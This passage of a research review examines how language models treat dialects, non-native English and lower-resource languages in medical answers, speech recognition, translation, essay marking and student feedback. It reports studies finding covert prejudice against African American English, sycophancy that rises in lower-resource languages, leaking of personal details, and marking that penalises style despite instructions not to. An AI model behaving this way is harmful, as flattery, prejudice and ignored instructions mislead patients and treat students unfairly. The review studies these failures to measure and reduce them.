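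When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 tended to describe them with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its top five words for people who wrote in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in an invented murder trial. Preference training had made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

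Misreading does not explain these results well. The adjectives resembled the stereotypes that white Americans reported in the 1930s, and further tests suggested that the models were not simply marking down all dialects or all departures from standard English. Few users ask a chatbot to describe a stranger's character from one tweet, but the prejudice would do more harm when someone uses a model to judge people by their writing, as a teacher or an admissions office might.

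In such settings the model often has to compare people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, from 1 to 5. Each pair consisted of a tweet in African American English and a human translation into standard English. The models rated the dialect versions worse, and the difference grew when they rated both versions together and when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) got positive descriptions when they mentioned race, which seems to conflict with the effect of naming the dialect, but their models were describing African Americans in general rather than rating a particular tweet labelled as dialect. The 2026 study used Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, so it shows that the prejudice persisted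 in models newer than those tested in 2024, but not whether it persists in the leading models of December 2026.

A school that asks a model to rank applicants' essays may therefore get more biased results than one that asks it to score each essay separately. Removing the names wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that models can infer students' identities from their essays.

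### Health and knowledge questions in different kinds of English

Dialect can also affect factual answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports on small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. On questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, that a model had answered correctly in standard English, its accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower for the African American or Singaporean English versions. This measure exaggerates the loss, because a score that starts at 100% can only fall. Accuracy across all the questions also fell on average, but by less.

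Problems with answers to health questions can arise before the language model starts to write. Many chatbots use a retriever, a program that searches a collection for relevant documents and passes them to the model. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on 112,165 answers written by doctors on a medical advice site. Each question's score was 1 divided by the position of the doctor's original answer in the retriever's results: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth.

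Tang and colleagues rewrote 4,999 questions in African American English, with three versions of each. All six retrievers scored lower on the rewritten questions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. The team then compared about 650 real questions that a classifier had linked to the dialect with a similar number in standard English. The gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.091 and was statistically significant for five of the six retrievers. On average, it was about 1.7 times as large as the gap for the rewritten questions, although one retriever had a smaller gap on the real ones.

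The real questions differed in topic as well as dialect. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the dialect group, and some topics may be harder to search for. A low score also doesn't prove that the patient gets bad information, because another doctor's equally good answer might come first.

People writing in a second language may get worse text back. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 versions of real requests for help with writing, varying how fluent the English was, and gave them to 34 freely downloadable models. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but their responses did mirror the vocabulary and organisation of the request. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. A student who asks for help because she finds it hard to organise an essay in English could thus receive a badly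 organised model essay. (Some mirroring is useful, since a learner may want simple vocabulary.)

Other tasks may be less sensitive. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested translation prompts and found that spelling errors did the most damage, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers did little. The errors mainly stopped models from following instructions and had less effect on translation quality. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a model translating a text has the source to follow, whereas a model writing an essay has only the user's prompt.

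Models can also interpret a lot of informal language. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) gives the example of a model linking "pins and needles in my arms" to the medical term paraesthesia. This phrase is common on health forums, so it is a much easier test than a rare dialect expression.

### Whether rewritten prompts resemble real ones

A fair criticism of many of these experiments is that they test artificial language. A rewrite may change the content, as when adding "maybe" makes a symptom less certain. It may also caricature the people it is supposed to represent. One of the rewritten questions in the retrieval study begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored in one patient". A real patient probably wouldn't write this, and a retriever that handles it badly might do much better with real African American English. Asking a language model to write the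 dialect doesn't solve the problem, because the results are often ungrammatical or stereotyped, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026).

De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study of reasoning questions in which rewrites by people lowered models' scores considerably more than rewrites by software that inserted dialect features according to fixed rules. This suggests that caricature is not the main problem with rewritten prompts, because caricature would exaggerate the harm. People presumably also change idioms and word order, which a list of grammatical rules would miss. They may change the meaning more too, so the larger drop in scores is not necessarily the more accurate measure of the harm.

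The real messages in the retrieval study may not all come from speakers of African American English. The classifier picked out questions such as "about 2 weeks ago she notice she had a lump", but people writing in a second language also leave out "-ed". Many other collections of authentic dialect consist of tweets and hip hop lyrics, which are often more stylised than ordinary conversation.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of these effects than on their existence. Tang and colleagues found a gap in both rewritten and real questions, and the two kinds of test have different flaws. The tweets in Kondapally and colleagues' study avoid caricature because people wrote them in the dialect before the standard versions were made. A stronger health test could do the same with patients' messages. Speakers of the dialect would describe symptoms in their own words, a translator would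 write the standard version, and clinicians would check that both contained the same medical facts. A neutral rewording of each message would show how much the answers change for reasons unrelated to dialect.

### Speech recognition in clinics and classrooms

Tests of speech recognition can use recordings of real speakers, so they largely avoid this objection. The usual measure is the word error rate:

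word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

A transcript with a low word error rate can still be unsafe. Suppose a patient says "I do not take the blue tablets any more". If the software writes "I do now take the blue tablets any more", it has made one error in nine words, a rate of 11%. If it writes "Um, I do not take those blue tablets any more now", it has made three errors, a rate of 33%. The second transcript is harmless, but the first could lead to a dangerous prescription.

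A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues found that major commercial speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers as for white speakers. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites this result and describes a 2025 study of clinical recordings in Germany, which found higher error rates for people born outside the country. The systems tested in 2020 are now out of date, but the German result suggests that accents still cause problems in medical settings.

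These errors matter more now that doctors are adopting software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that one component transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers, and a language model then turns the transcript into a structured note. Mistakes in the transcript, such as a wrong drug or dose, carry over into the note, which may be so fluent that the doctor has no reason to suspect an error. The paper also cites Koenecke and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that such errors do the most harm to people with speech or language disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents, and that developers should test their tools on much more varied recordings.

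An average over the whole consultation can hide these errors, because doctors tend to speak at length and patients give shorter, less certain replies. If the doctor says 800 words with a 5% error rate and the patient says 200 words with a 20% error rate, the overall rate is only 8%. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of speech systems, reports a similar problem with clinical speech that mixes languages, which produces many errors in the words that matter for the task even when overall recognition looks acceptable. Developers can report separate error rates for patients, and for drug names, doses and words such as "not".

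In a children's reading test, the child reads a passage aloud and software counts the words read correctly in a minute, so a recognition error can directly lower the child's score. Suppose two children each read 100 words correctly, but the software wrongly rejects 2% of the words in one child's accent and 10% in the other's. They score 98 and 90, and the second child might be put in a lower reading group. A child who speaks African American English may also see "she walks", understand it and say "she walk". De Timmerman and colleagues note that schools already routinely assess children who speak the dialect against mainstream English norms, so software trained to match teachers' marks could learn to count this as a reading error. The findings for adults make these risks plausible but don't show how large they are for children. A school could find out by asking teachers who know the dialect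 to score a sample of the same recordings.

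## Performance across languages

Language models may answer a health question much worse in Zulu or Hausa than in English. The gap depends heavily on the model. On recent medical tests, the best commercial models are a few points less accurate in Zulu, while some freely downloadable models lose most of their accuracy.

### Why quality falls in some languages

The main reason models perform worse in some languages is probably a shortage of training text. Over 92% of GPT-3's training text came from English sources, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. A language with few web pages has even fewer about kidney disease, so a model may handle everyday Yoruba but not know the medical vocabulary. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) links performance in African languages to the amount of data available, with Wolof among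 the weakest. Performance also depends on the task. Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili and Zulu texts by topic about as well as English ones, but a model can often do this by recognising a few familiar words.

Splitting words into small fragments, which are harder to learn from, makes the shortage worse. Suppose a model needs 1.3 tokens for the average English word and 4 for the average word in another language. A 20-word question then takes 26 tokens in English and 80 in the other language. A company that charges by the token will also charge about three times as much. (Some of the difference can come from grammar, since a single Zulu word may express what English needs several words for.)

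Medical terms can also be difficult to translate. A Thai clinician who advised on *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, explained that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors use the English ones. A model that translates every term may produce correct Thai that a Thai doctor finds hard to follow.

Developers also do most of their safety training in English. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six small open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two supplied replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. The agreeing reply was the more probable one more often in languages almost absent from the models' training than in high-resource languages, by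 11 to 36 percentage points. The gap was about as wide on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and substance use, as on harmless ones. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with safety filters, which scored highest in English and lower in African languages.

These causes are hard to separate, because a language with little training text usually also has little safety training and words that are split into many tokens. One model that Shah and colleagues tested, Sarvam-M, has tokens and training data designed for particular languages. It was no more sycophantic in lower-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but it had the largest increase of any model in the languages its developers had left out. This suggests that covering a language matters more than model size.

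### "Better to ask in English"

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and compared its answers with those written by experts. On 1,134 questions based on articles from a health website, the model contradicted the expert answer 3 times in English, 5 times in Spanish, 14 times in Chinese and 47 times in Hindi, even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers.

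The study also used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers, which is a weakness, although medical annotators agreed with most of its labels in a sample. The researchers found only one annotator for Hindi. Still, the differences were large, and the paper's title was reasonable advice in 2023 for anyone fluent in English. It was less useful to people who would have struggled to describe their symptoms in English, and useless to those who knew no English.

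### HealMed: nine languages and 14 models

HealMed, a benchmark from August 2026, has 1,000 items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. In each language, 300 items are multiple-choice questions, 300 ask whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, and 400 need a written answer. Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts worked on the benchmark over two years, and two experts checked every translated item.

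The team tested 14 models on the 600 items with fixed answers. They defined a model's resource gap as its average accuracy in the first six languages minus its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five commercial models, and reached 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese, so grouping Thai with Swahili and Zulu hides how badly many of them do in Zulu.

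The full results make the differences between models clearer. This table averages each model's accuracy over the four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
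| MedGemma-27B | 80.0% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.0% | 71.3% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

Qwen scores higher than Gemma in English, but it is a much worse choice for a clinic whose patients write in Zulu.

Some of the lowest scores probably don't measure medical knowledge. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, got 1 of 75 questions right in one Zulu set, whereas random guessing among five options would get about 15 right. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer. This is no better for users, but developers might be able to fix it more easily than missing knowledge.

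Medical training did not close the gap. In the HealMed team's tests, MedGemma, a version of Gemma that Google trained further for medicine, scored 13 points higher than Gemma in English but 13 points lower in Zulu. However, Yang, Li and colleagues found that MedGemma outperformed Gemma in all 12 languages they tested, including Zulu. The HealMed team ran each question once and allowed very short answers, so MedGemma's Zulu result in their tests may partly reflect the format. Both teams agree that medical training doesn't reliably help across languages. Yang, Li and colleagues found that some medical models were more than 20% less accurate than the general models they came from.

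GPT-5.5 scored the written answers of ten models from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and safety. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, but the eight open models all did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. GPT-5.5 found faulty medical terms in 64.2% of Zulu answers, and the wrong language or a confusing mixture of languages in 30.9%.

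Medical experts checked the judge's scores on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The judge's scores closely matched the experts' in Thai but were 0.76 points too low in Japanese and 0.44 points too low in Chinese. Both errors are larger than the average loss the benchmark reports for any higher-resource language (0.09 to 0.27 points), so the small losses in Japanese and Chinese may not be real. Nobody checked the judge's scores in Swahili or Zulu, where the reported losses were 0.94 and 1.26 points. An error as large as the one in Japanese could account for more than half of either loss.

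### What translated tests measure

Most multilingual benchmarks are machine translations of English ones, so a low score can mean a weak model, a bad translation or both. The HealMed team could study this because they kept the original machine translations and ran the models on both the original and revised versions. To allow for changes between runs, they subtracted the change in each model's score on the English questions, which had stayed the same.

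Correcting the machine translations raised some scores and lowered others. A score can rise when the correction fixes an error that changed the question, such as "discharge from the wound" translated as "release from hospital". A score can fall if the machine translation stayed close to English wording that the model handles well and the expert replaced it with what a local doctor would write. On the written answers, the corrected versions scored lower in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The team suggests that the judge may have given higher scores to answers that matched the literal wording of machine translations.

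On the items with fixed answers, scores changed by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai and 3.8 in Swahili, ignoring the direction of the change. Chance probably explains part of this. Reviewers had changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, compared with 12.1% in German (including formatting fixes), yet scores changed more in Zulu. The models answered each question once with some randomness, and in a set of 75 questions each answer is worth 1.3 points. Ignoring direction also stops random rises and falls from cancelling out.

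Changes of this size are too small to explain a 29-point loss in Zulu, but they are as large as the commercial models' resource gaps. A machine-translated test can therefore show that a model fails in Zulu, but it is a poor way to decide which of two good models handles Zulu better.

Yang, Li and colleagues built GlobMed, the dataset that supplied seven of the eight machine translations for HealMed. GlobMed's own benchmark covers more models and languages than HealMed, with five runs of every test for 56 models in 12 languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Models also did worse in most other high-resource languages than in English when the questions were originally in English, but the differences among high-resource languages were notably smaller when the questions were originally in Spanish. Some of English's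 apparent advantage may therefore arise because most test questions were written in English.

The GlobMed team had experts check only samples of the translations and reported quality ratings for six languages, not including Wolof or Zulu. GlobMed's Wolof and Zulu scores are therefore harder to interpret than the corresponding scores in HealMed.

### Admitting uncertainty and explaining a diagnosis

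*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by starting from health pages that professionals had already translated. The benchmark has 28,800 items in 15 languages and covers 18 tasks besides accuracy, such as admitting uncertainty, avoiding stereotypes and protecting private information. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the translated pages, and native speakers checked a sample in each language.

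In one task, the prompt instructed the model not to answer if it was unsure. Phi-4-mini, a small model, declined to answer in 90.7% of cases in the middle group of languages (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) but only 24.5% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell only from 90.7% to 84.0%. A patient who relies on a chatbot not to answer when it is unsure would get far less protection from the smaller model in those four languages. The measure is flawed, though, because a model that never answered would get a perfect score.

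Ghosh and colleagues conclude that privacy also gets worse in lower-resource languages, but their figures vary by model. DeepSeek-R1 leaked personal details in 73% to 75% of cases in every language group, and Llama-3.2-3B leaked less in the lowest-resource group than in the highest. Results on the stereotype test are also hard to compare across languages, because the test gives higher scores for gender-neutral words and Swahili and Bengali pronouns don't mark gender. The 13 models in the study are older than most of the commercial ones in HealMed.

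Prompting a model in one language rather than another can affect its reasoning, even when both have plenty of text. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 clinical vignettes in French and English. Two physicians scored each response out of 18 for its reasoning and final diagnosis. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points. The physicians had written the vignettes in French and translated them into English, so any loss in translation should have lowered the English scores.

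The final diagnosis hardly changed, and the difference was significant for only one model, Llama-3.1-405B. Most of the loss was in the reasoning. In French, for example, GPT-4-Turbo was less likely to mention other illnesses that could explain the symptoms, so a doctor checking its work would have had fewer alternatives to consider, even when its diagnosis was right.

OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference between the two languages, but its median score was the full 18 points in both, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The two physicians also often disagreed about the scores, particularly o3's. The team tested o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025 and the older models in 2024, so the results don't show whether the gap persists in current models.

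### Translating medical instructions

Hospitals can also use language models to translate what doctors have written in English. A wrong dose in translated discharge instructions could seriously harm a patient, who may have no way to check it. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of children's discharge instructions, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole.

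Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested four newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, on translating 22 patient documents into eight languages. Each model translated the documents and then translated the results back into English. Software scored how closely the meaning of the back-translations matched the originals, with 1 being the closest match. The average score was 0.948 for high-resource languages such as Spanish and 0.952 for the two lowest-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The difference was not statistically significant, and using a different model for the translation back into English barely changed the scores.

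This is encouraging, but no bilingual person read the translations for errors. Similarity scores often miss small, dangerous mistakes. If "one tablet every 12 hours" became "one tablet every 2 hours", nearly all of a long document would still match. The Tagalog translations also kept 68% of the English medical terms, and the test could not show whether patients would understand them. On another measure, which compared the translations with professional ones, the high-resource languages scored better (0.879 against 0.837).

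The documents were vaccine information sheets and cancer leaflets. Professional translations already existed, and the models may have seen some of them during training. Discharge instructions are probably harder to translate because they contain hurried abbreviations and details specific to each patient. Before relying on a model for these, a hospital could have bilingual clinicians check its translations of a sample of the hospital's own instructions, especially the doses, dates and warnings.

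### Tutoring, marking and science

There is much less evidence from education. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) covers 11 languages and four models, but language models played both the tutor and the student. Hints in English could improve the simulated student's results, although the best arrangement varied by language and model. This result may not apply to children, because a model trained mostly on English will use English hints more easily than a child who barely reads English. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) describes the use of language models to teach lower-resource African languages as largely unexplored.

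*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that evaluate text in English, Spanish and Basque. The models' judgements were more consistent across languages when the rubric stayed in English than when the researchers translated it. A school using such models to mark essays might therefore not need to translate its rubrics. But a model could still be consistently too harsh on Basque essays, so the school would need to compare the model's marks with those of teachers who read Basque.

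The best evidence on science comes from BioNLI, a set of items in both HealMed and GlobMed. The model reads experimental evidence from a research abstract and decides whether it supports a conclusion. In one item, the abstract describes a test of the drug sucralfate on ulcers in rats, but the conclusion credits a different drug. In HealMed, Gemini-3-Flash got 79.3% right in English, 71.3% in German and 70.0% in Zulu. Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.0% in English and 70.7% in both German and Zulu. Scores fell almost as much in German as in Zulu, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. The models may have done better in English because they had already seen the original abstracts in that language.

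GlobMed's results on the same task show that accuracy can be misleading when there are only two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50.2% in English and 70.9% in Yoruba, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.4% in English and 69.3% in Wolof. These models almost certainly don't understand Yoruba and Wolof better than English. A model that can't follow the text may keep giving the same answer, and will score well if that answer is usually correct.

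### Will better models close the gap?

Newer models tend to handle more languages, but progress in English doesn't automatically carry over, so other languages may still need special effort. GPT-3.5 struggled in Hindi in 2023, and three years later GPT-5.4 answered medical questions as well in Swahili as in English. However, Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scored slightly higher than the year-older o4-mini on HealMed's multiple-choice questions in English, but its score fell by 12 points in Zulu, compared with 9 for o4-mini.

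Many people also use much weaker models. A clinic with poor internet access may need one small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and one leading model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, in English and Hausa. The questions covered malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well two months into a six-month treatment asks whether to stop. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one.

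The small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the leading model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. The test had only 12 questions in each language and 128 responses, and the raters often disagreed about which answers were harmful. The second rater put the small models' Hausa average at 0.18 rather than −0.03, but both raters found a very large difference between the small models and the leading one.

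The cost of running a model may matter more than whether it is open. The open models in HealMed date from September 2024 to May 2025, and most of the commercial ones are newer, so any gap between the two groups could reflect age as well as openness. In GlobMed, the open models gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 75% across the 12 languages, close to the best commercial model's 77%. Both open models are far too large for an ordinary laptop. Small models may improve, particularly if developers train them on more languages, but a clinic choosing one now needs to test it in its patients' languages.

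For many languages, nobody has measured the performance gap. *Nsanku* (2026) tests translation in 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark. Good results in Swahili and Zulu are very weak evidence that a system works well in these languages, most of which probably have far less training text.

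## Marking and feedback for students

Grammar should not affect the medical advice a patient gets, but it is sometimes part of what a teacher is marking. So researchers have to decide what a mark should measure before they can tell whether a language model marks some students unfairly.

### One answer in two tests

In educational testing, a construct is the knowledge or skill that an examiner wants to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is any difference in scores caused by something else, such as handwriting in a physics exam.

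Suppose a question asks why unemployment rose after the 1929 stock market crash, and a student writes: "Many bank was closing and people lose their saving. They stop to buy things, so factory fire the worker." In a history test, this answer deserves credit for a complete chain of causes, from bank failures to lost savings, lower spending and job losses. Taking off marks for the missing plurals would put the student below a classmate who knows the same history. In an English test, it is fair to give a lower mark for the same errors, because control of plurals and tenses is part of what the test is meant to measure.

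Grammatical errors can matter in a history test if they obscure the meaning. A student who writes "Germany was invade Poland" leaves the examiner unsure who attacked whom.

### How a language model scores an essay

Researchers have studied automated essay scoring since the 1960s. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) names its two main requirements as reliability, meaning that scoring is consistent, and validity, meaning that scores reflect what the exam is meant to measure. If an exam is meant to test only knowledge of history, a model that takes two marks off every essay with weak grammar is reliable but not valid.

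The simplest way to mark an essay with a language model is to put the essay in a prompt and ask for a score. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to act as an expert grader and score the essay's overall quality from 1 to 6. The prompt included the student's school grade, the assignment and the essay. It did not define quality, so it did not control how much grammar counted. A teacher marking history could add a rubric that awards points for causes and evidence and excludes grammar.

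Developers can also train a model further on essays that people have marked. Each training example pairs the rubric, the topic and an essay with the human score. This training usually improves the model's agreement with human raters, but the model can also learn their prejudices.

### Comparing marks at equal human scores

The usual fairness check compares essays from different groups that received the same human score. Comparing each group's average is simpler but can mislead, because models tend to give weak essays slightly too much and strong essays slightly too little. In this invented example, the model treats both groups identically:

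| Human score | Model's score in both groups | Essays in group A | Essays in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 80 |

Human raters give group A's essays an average score of 2.4 and group B's 3.6, while the model gives them 2.7 and 3.3. Compared with the human raters, the model seems to favour group A by 0.6 points, even though it gives equal scores to essays with equal human scores. If the model then took 0.2 points off every essay in group A, that group's average would fall to 2.5. This is still above its human average, so the model would still seem to favour group A despite penalising it. Comparing essays with the same human score would reveal the 0.2-point penalty.

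Like the comparison of triage levels with doctors' admissions, this check can't reveal a bias that the model shares with the human raters.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Gemma 3, a freely downloadable model, on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays were split equally among speakers of 11 first languages, and the model had been further trained on 480 other essays. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band (low, medium or high), the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It rated 48% of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

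The number of training essays from each language doesn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed offers two possible explanations. The model's scores may depend on features of the writing that the rubric doesn't cover, which would be bias. Or the bands may be too wide. "Medium" covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, so one group's medium essays may be better than another's. The published results give some support to the second explanation. German speakers had the largest share of essays in the high band and the largest advantage within bands, Japanese speakers were at or near the bottom on both, and the other languages fell in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of about 0.96). A group with many high essays probably also has many that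 only just missed the high band. This doesn't rule out bias as well, and the public data don't include the exact human scores that could settle the question.

### Marking content written in weak or informal English

TOEFL tests English, so at least some language features should affect its scores, but a penalty for weak English is much harder to defend in science. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined automatic scoring of middle school students' written science answers. It found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 30,000 or about 1,000 of them, but possible problems with only about 200. A school system that trains a scorer on its own students' answers could therefore have enough data overall but too little from English learners.

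*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports that AI scoring gives weak writers in physics lower marks than their understanding merits. It also cites a 2025 study that found no difference in how accurately language models scored the content of texts by native and non-native speakers. Both findings can be right, because many non-native speakers write well and some native speakers write badly. A comparison by first language could miss a penalty that falls on weak writers in both groups.

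Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of style by rewriting the same answers. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three versions of every answer: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two models marked them out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, informal language or style. The essays lost marks anyway:

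| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant loss (0.40 points). A model can check that x = 4 however the student explains it, but the strength of an argument depends partly on its wording.

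The essay results probably overstate the bias. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, and some rewrites are caricatures, such as a maths solution that ends in "boom x = 4". They gave each question one human score and did not have people mark the rewritten versions, so they can't rule out that some essays became less clear or persuasive. Still, the results show that a teacher can't rely on a prompt to make a model ignore style. A teacher could test a model by correcting the grammar in a few real history essays, without changing the content, and comparing the model's marks for the two versions.

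Dialect makes it harder to say what counts as an error. A test of standard written English may require "she walks" rather than "she walk" from a student who speaks African American English, provided that students know it measures this, but a science test has no reason to. Models have shown prejudice against tweets in the dialect, so they may plausibly also give lower marks to students who write in it. Neither Gayed nor Jadhav and colleagues tested the dialect, so their results don't show how large the penalty would be.

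### Feedback on 600 identical essays

Comments can differ between students even when their marks are the same. *Marked Pedagogies* tested whether telling a model about a student changes its comments on an essay. It used 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) to act as an English teacher and write comments on each essay to help the student revise.

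The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White". Other versions of the sentence described the student's sex, achievement, motivation, learning disability or status as an English learner. Everything else stayed the same, as in other paired tests.

To find these differences, the researchers compared word counts. Suppose "evidence" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of feedback for students labelled White and 200 times in 100,000 words for students labelled Black. The odds that a given word is "evidence" are then about 1.5 times as high in the first set. Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by its standard error gives a z-score, here about 4.4. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as significant. A word that appears three times in one set and once in the other has a higher ratio but a z-score of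 only about 1, because such small counts could easily differ by chance. The researchers also adjusted the ratios for rare words, excluded words with fewer than 30 appearances and kept those that were significant in more than one model.

| Label | Compared with | Some words that became more common | Some words that became less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, unclear, grammar |
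| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, polished | evidence, vague, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | specific, data, explain |
| English learner | No label | spelling, tense, verb | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No label | great, simpler, shorter | analysis, reasoning, compelling |
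| Unmotivated | Motivated | great, love, interesting | nuanced, structure, strengthen |
| Low achievement | High achievement | spelling, error, unclear | excellent, compelling, nuanced |

Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less substantive criticism than the comparison groups. One comment to a girl began "I love your confidence", and GPT-4o told an Asian student to capitalise "I" to show self-respect. White students were more often told to avoid the first person and support their claims with evidence. Low achievers, by contrast with most of the other groups, received less praise and more corrections of spelling and grammar.

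The researchers also measured what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 most distinctive words for each label, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The Black label raised the share of its words from 1.0% with no label to 2.9%, and the English-learner label raised the share of its words from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen these words for being more common under the label in the same feedback. The White label also raised the share of words distinctive of the Black label, by 0.35 percentage points, so some of the effect comes from mentioning race at all.

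Names had a weaker and less consistent effect than labels. When the prompt gave a name such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily instead of a label, the feedback used somewhat more of the words associated with the Black label for Black names. For names that were not White or not male, it used slightly more of the words associated with learning disability and low motivation. These effects were often noisy. A teacher who pastes in an essay with a name at the top can therefore expect a much smaller shift than the table suggests.

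Word counts don't measure how much worse the feedback was. A comment can ask for proof without using the word "evidence", and the researchers did not have teachers rate the comments or students revise their essays. The distinctive words for race and sex also varied with the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of the top words appeared for both topics. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so a school choosing a product in December 2026 would need to repeat the test on that product.

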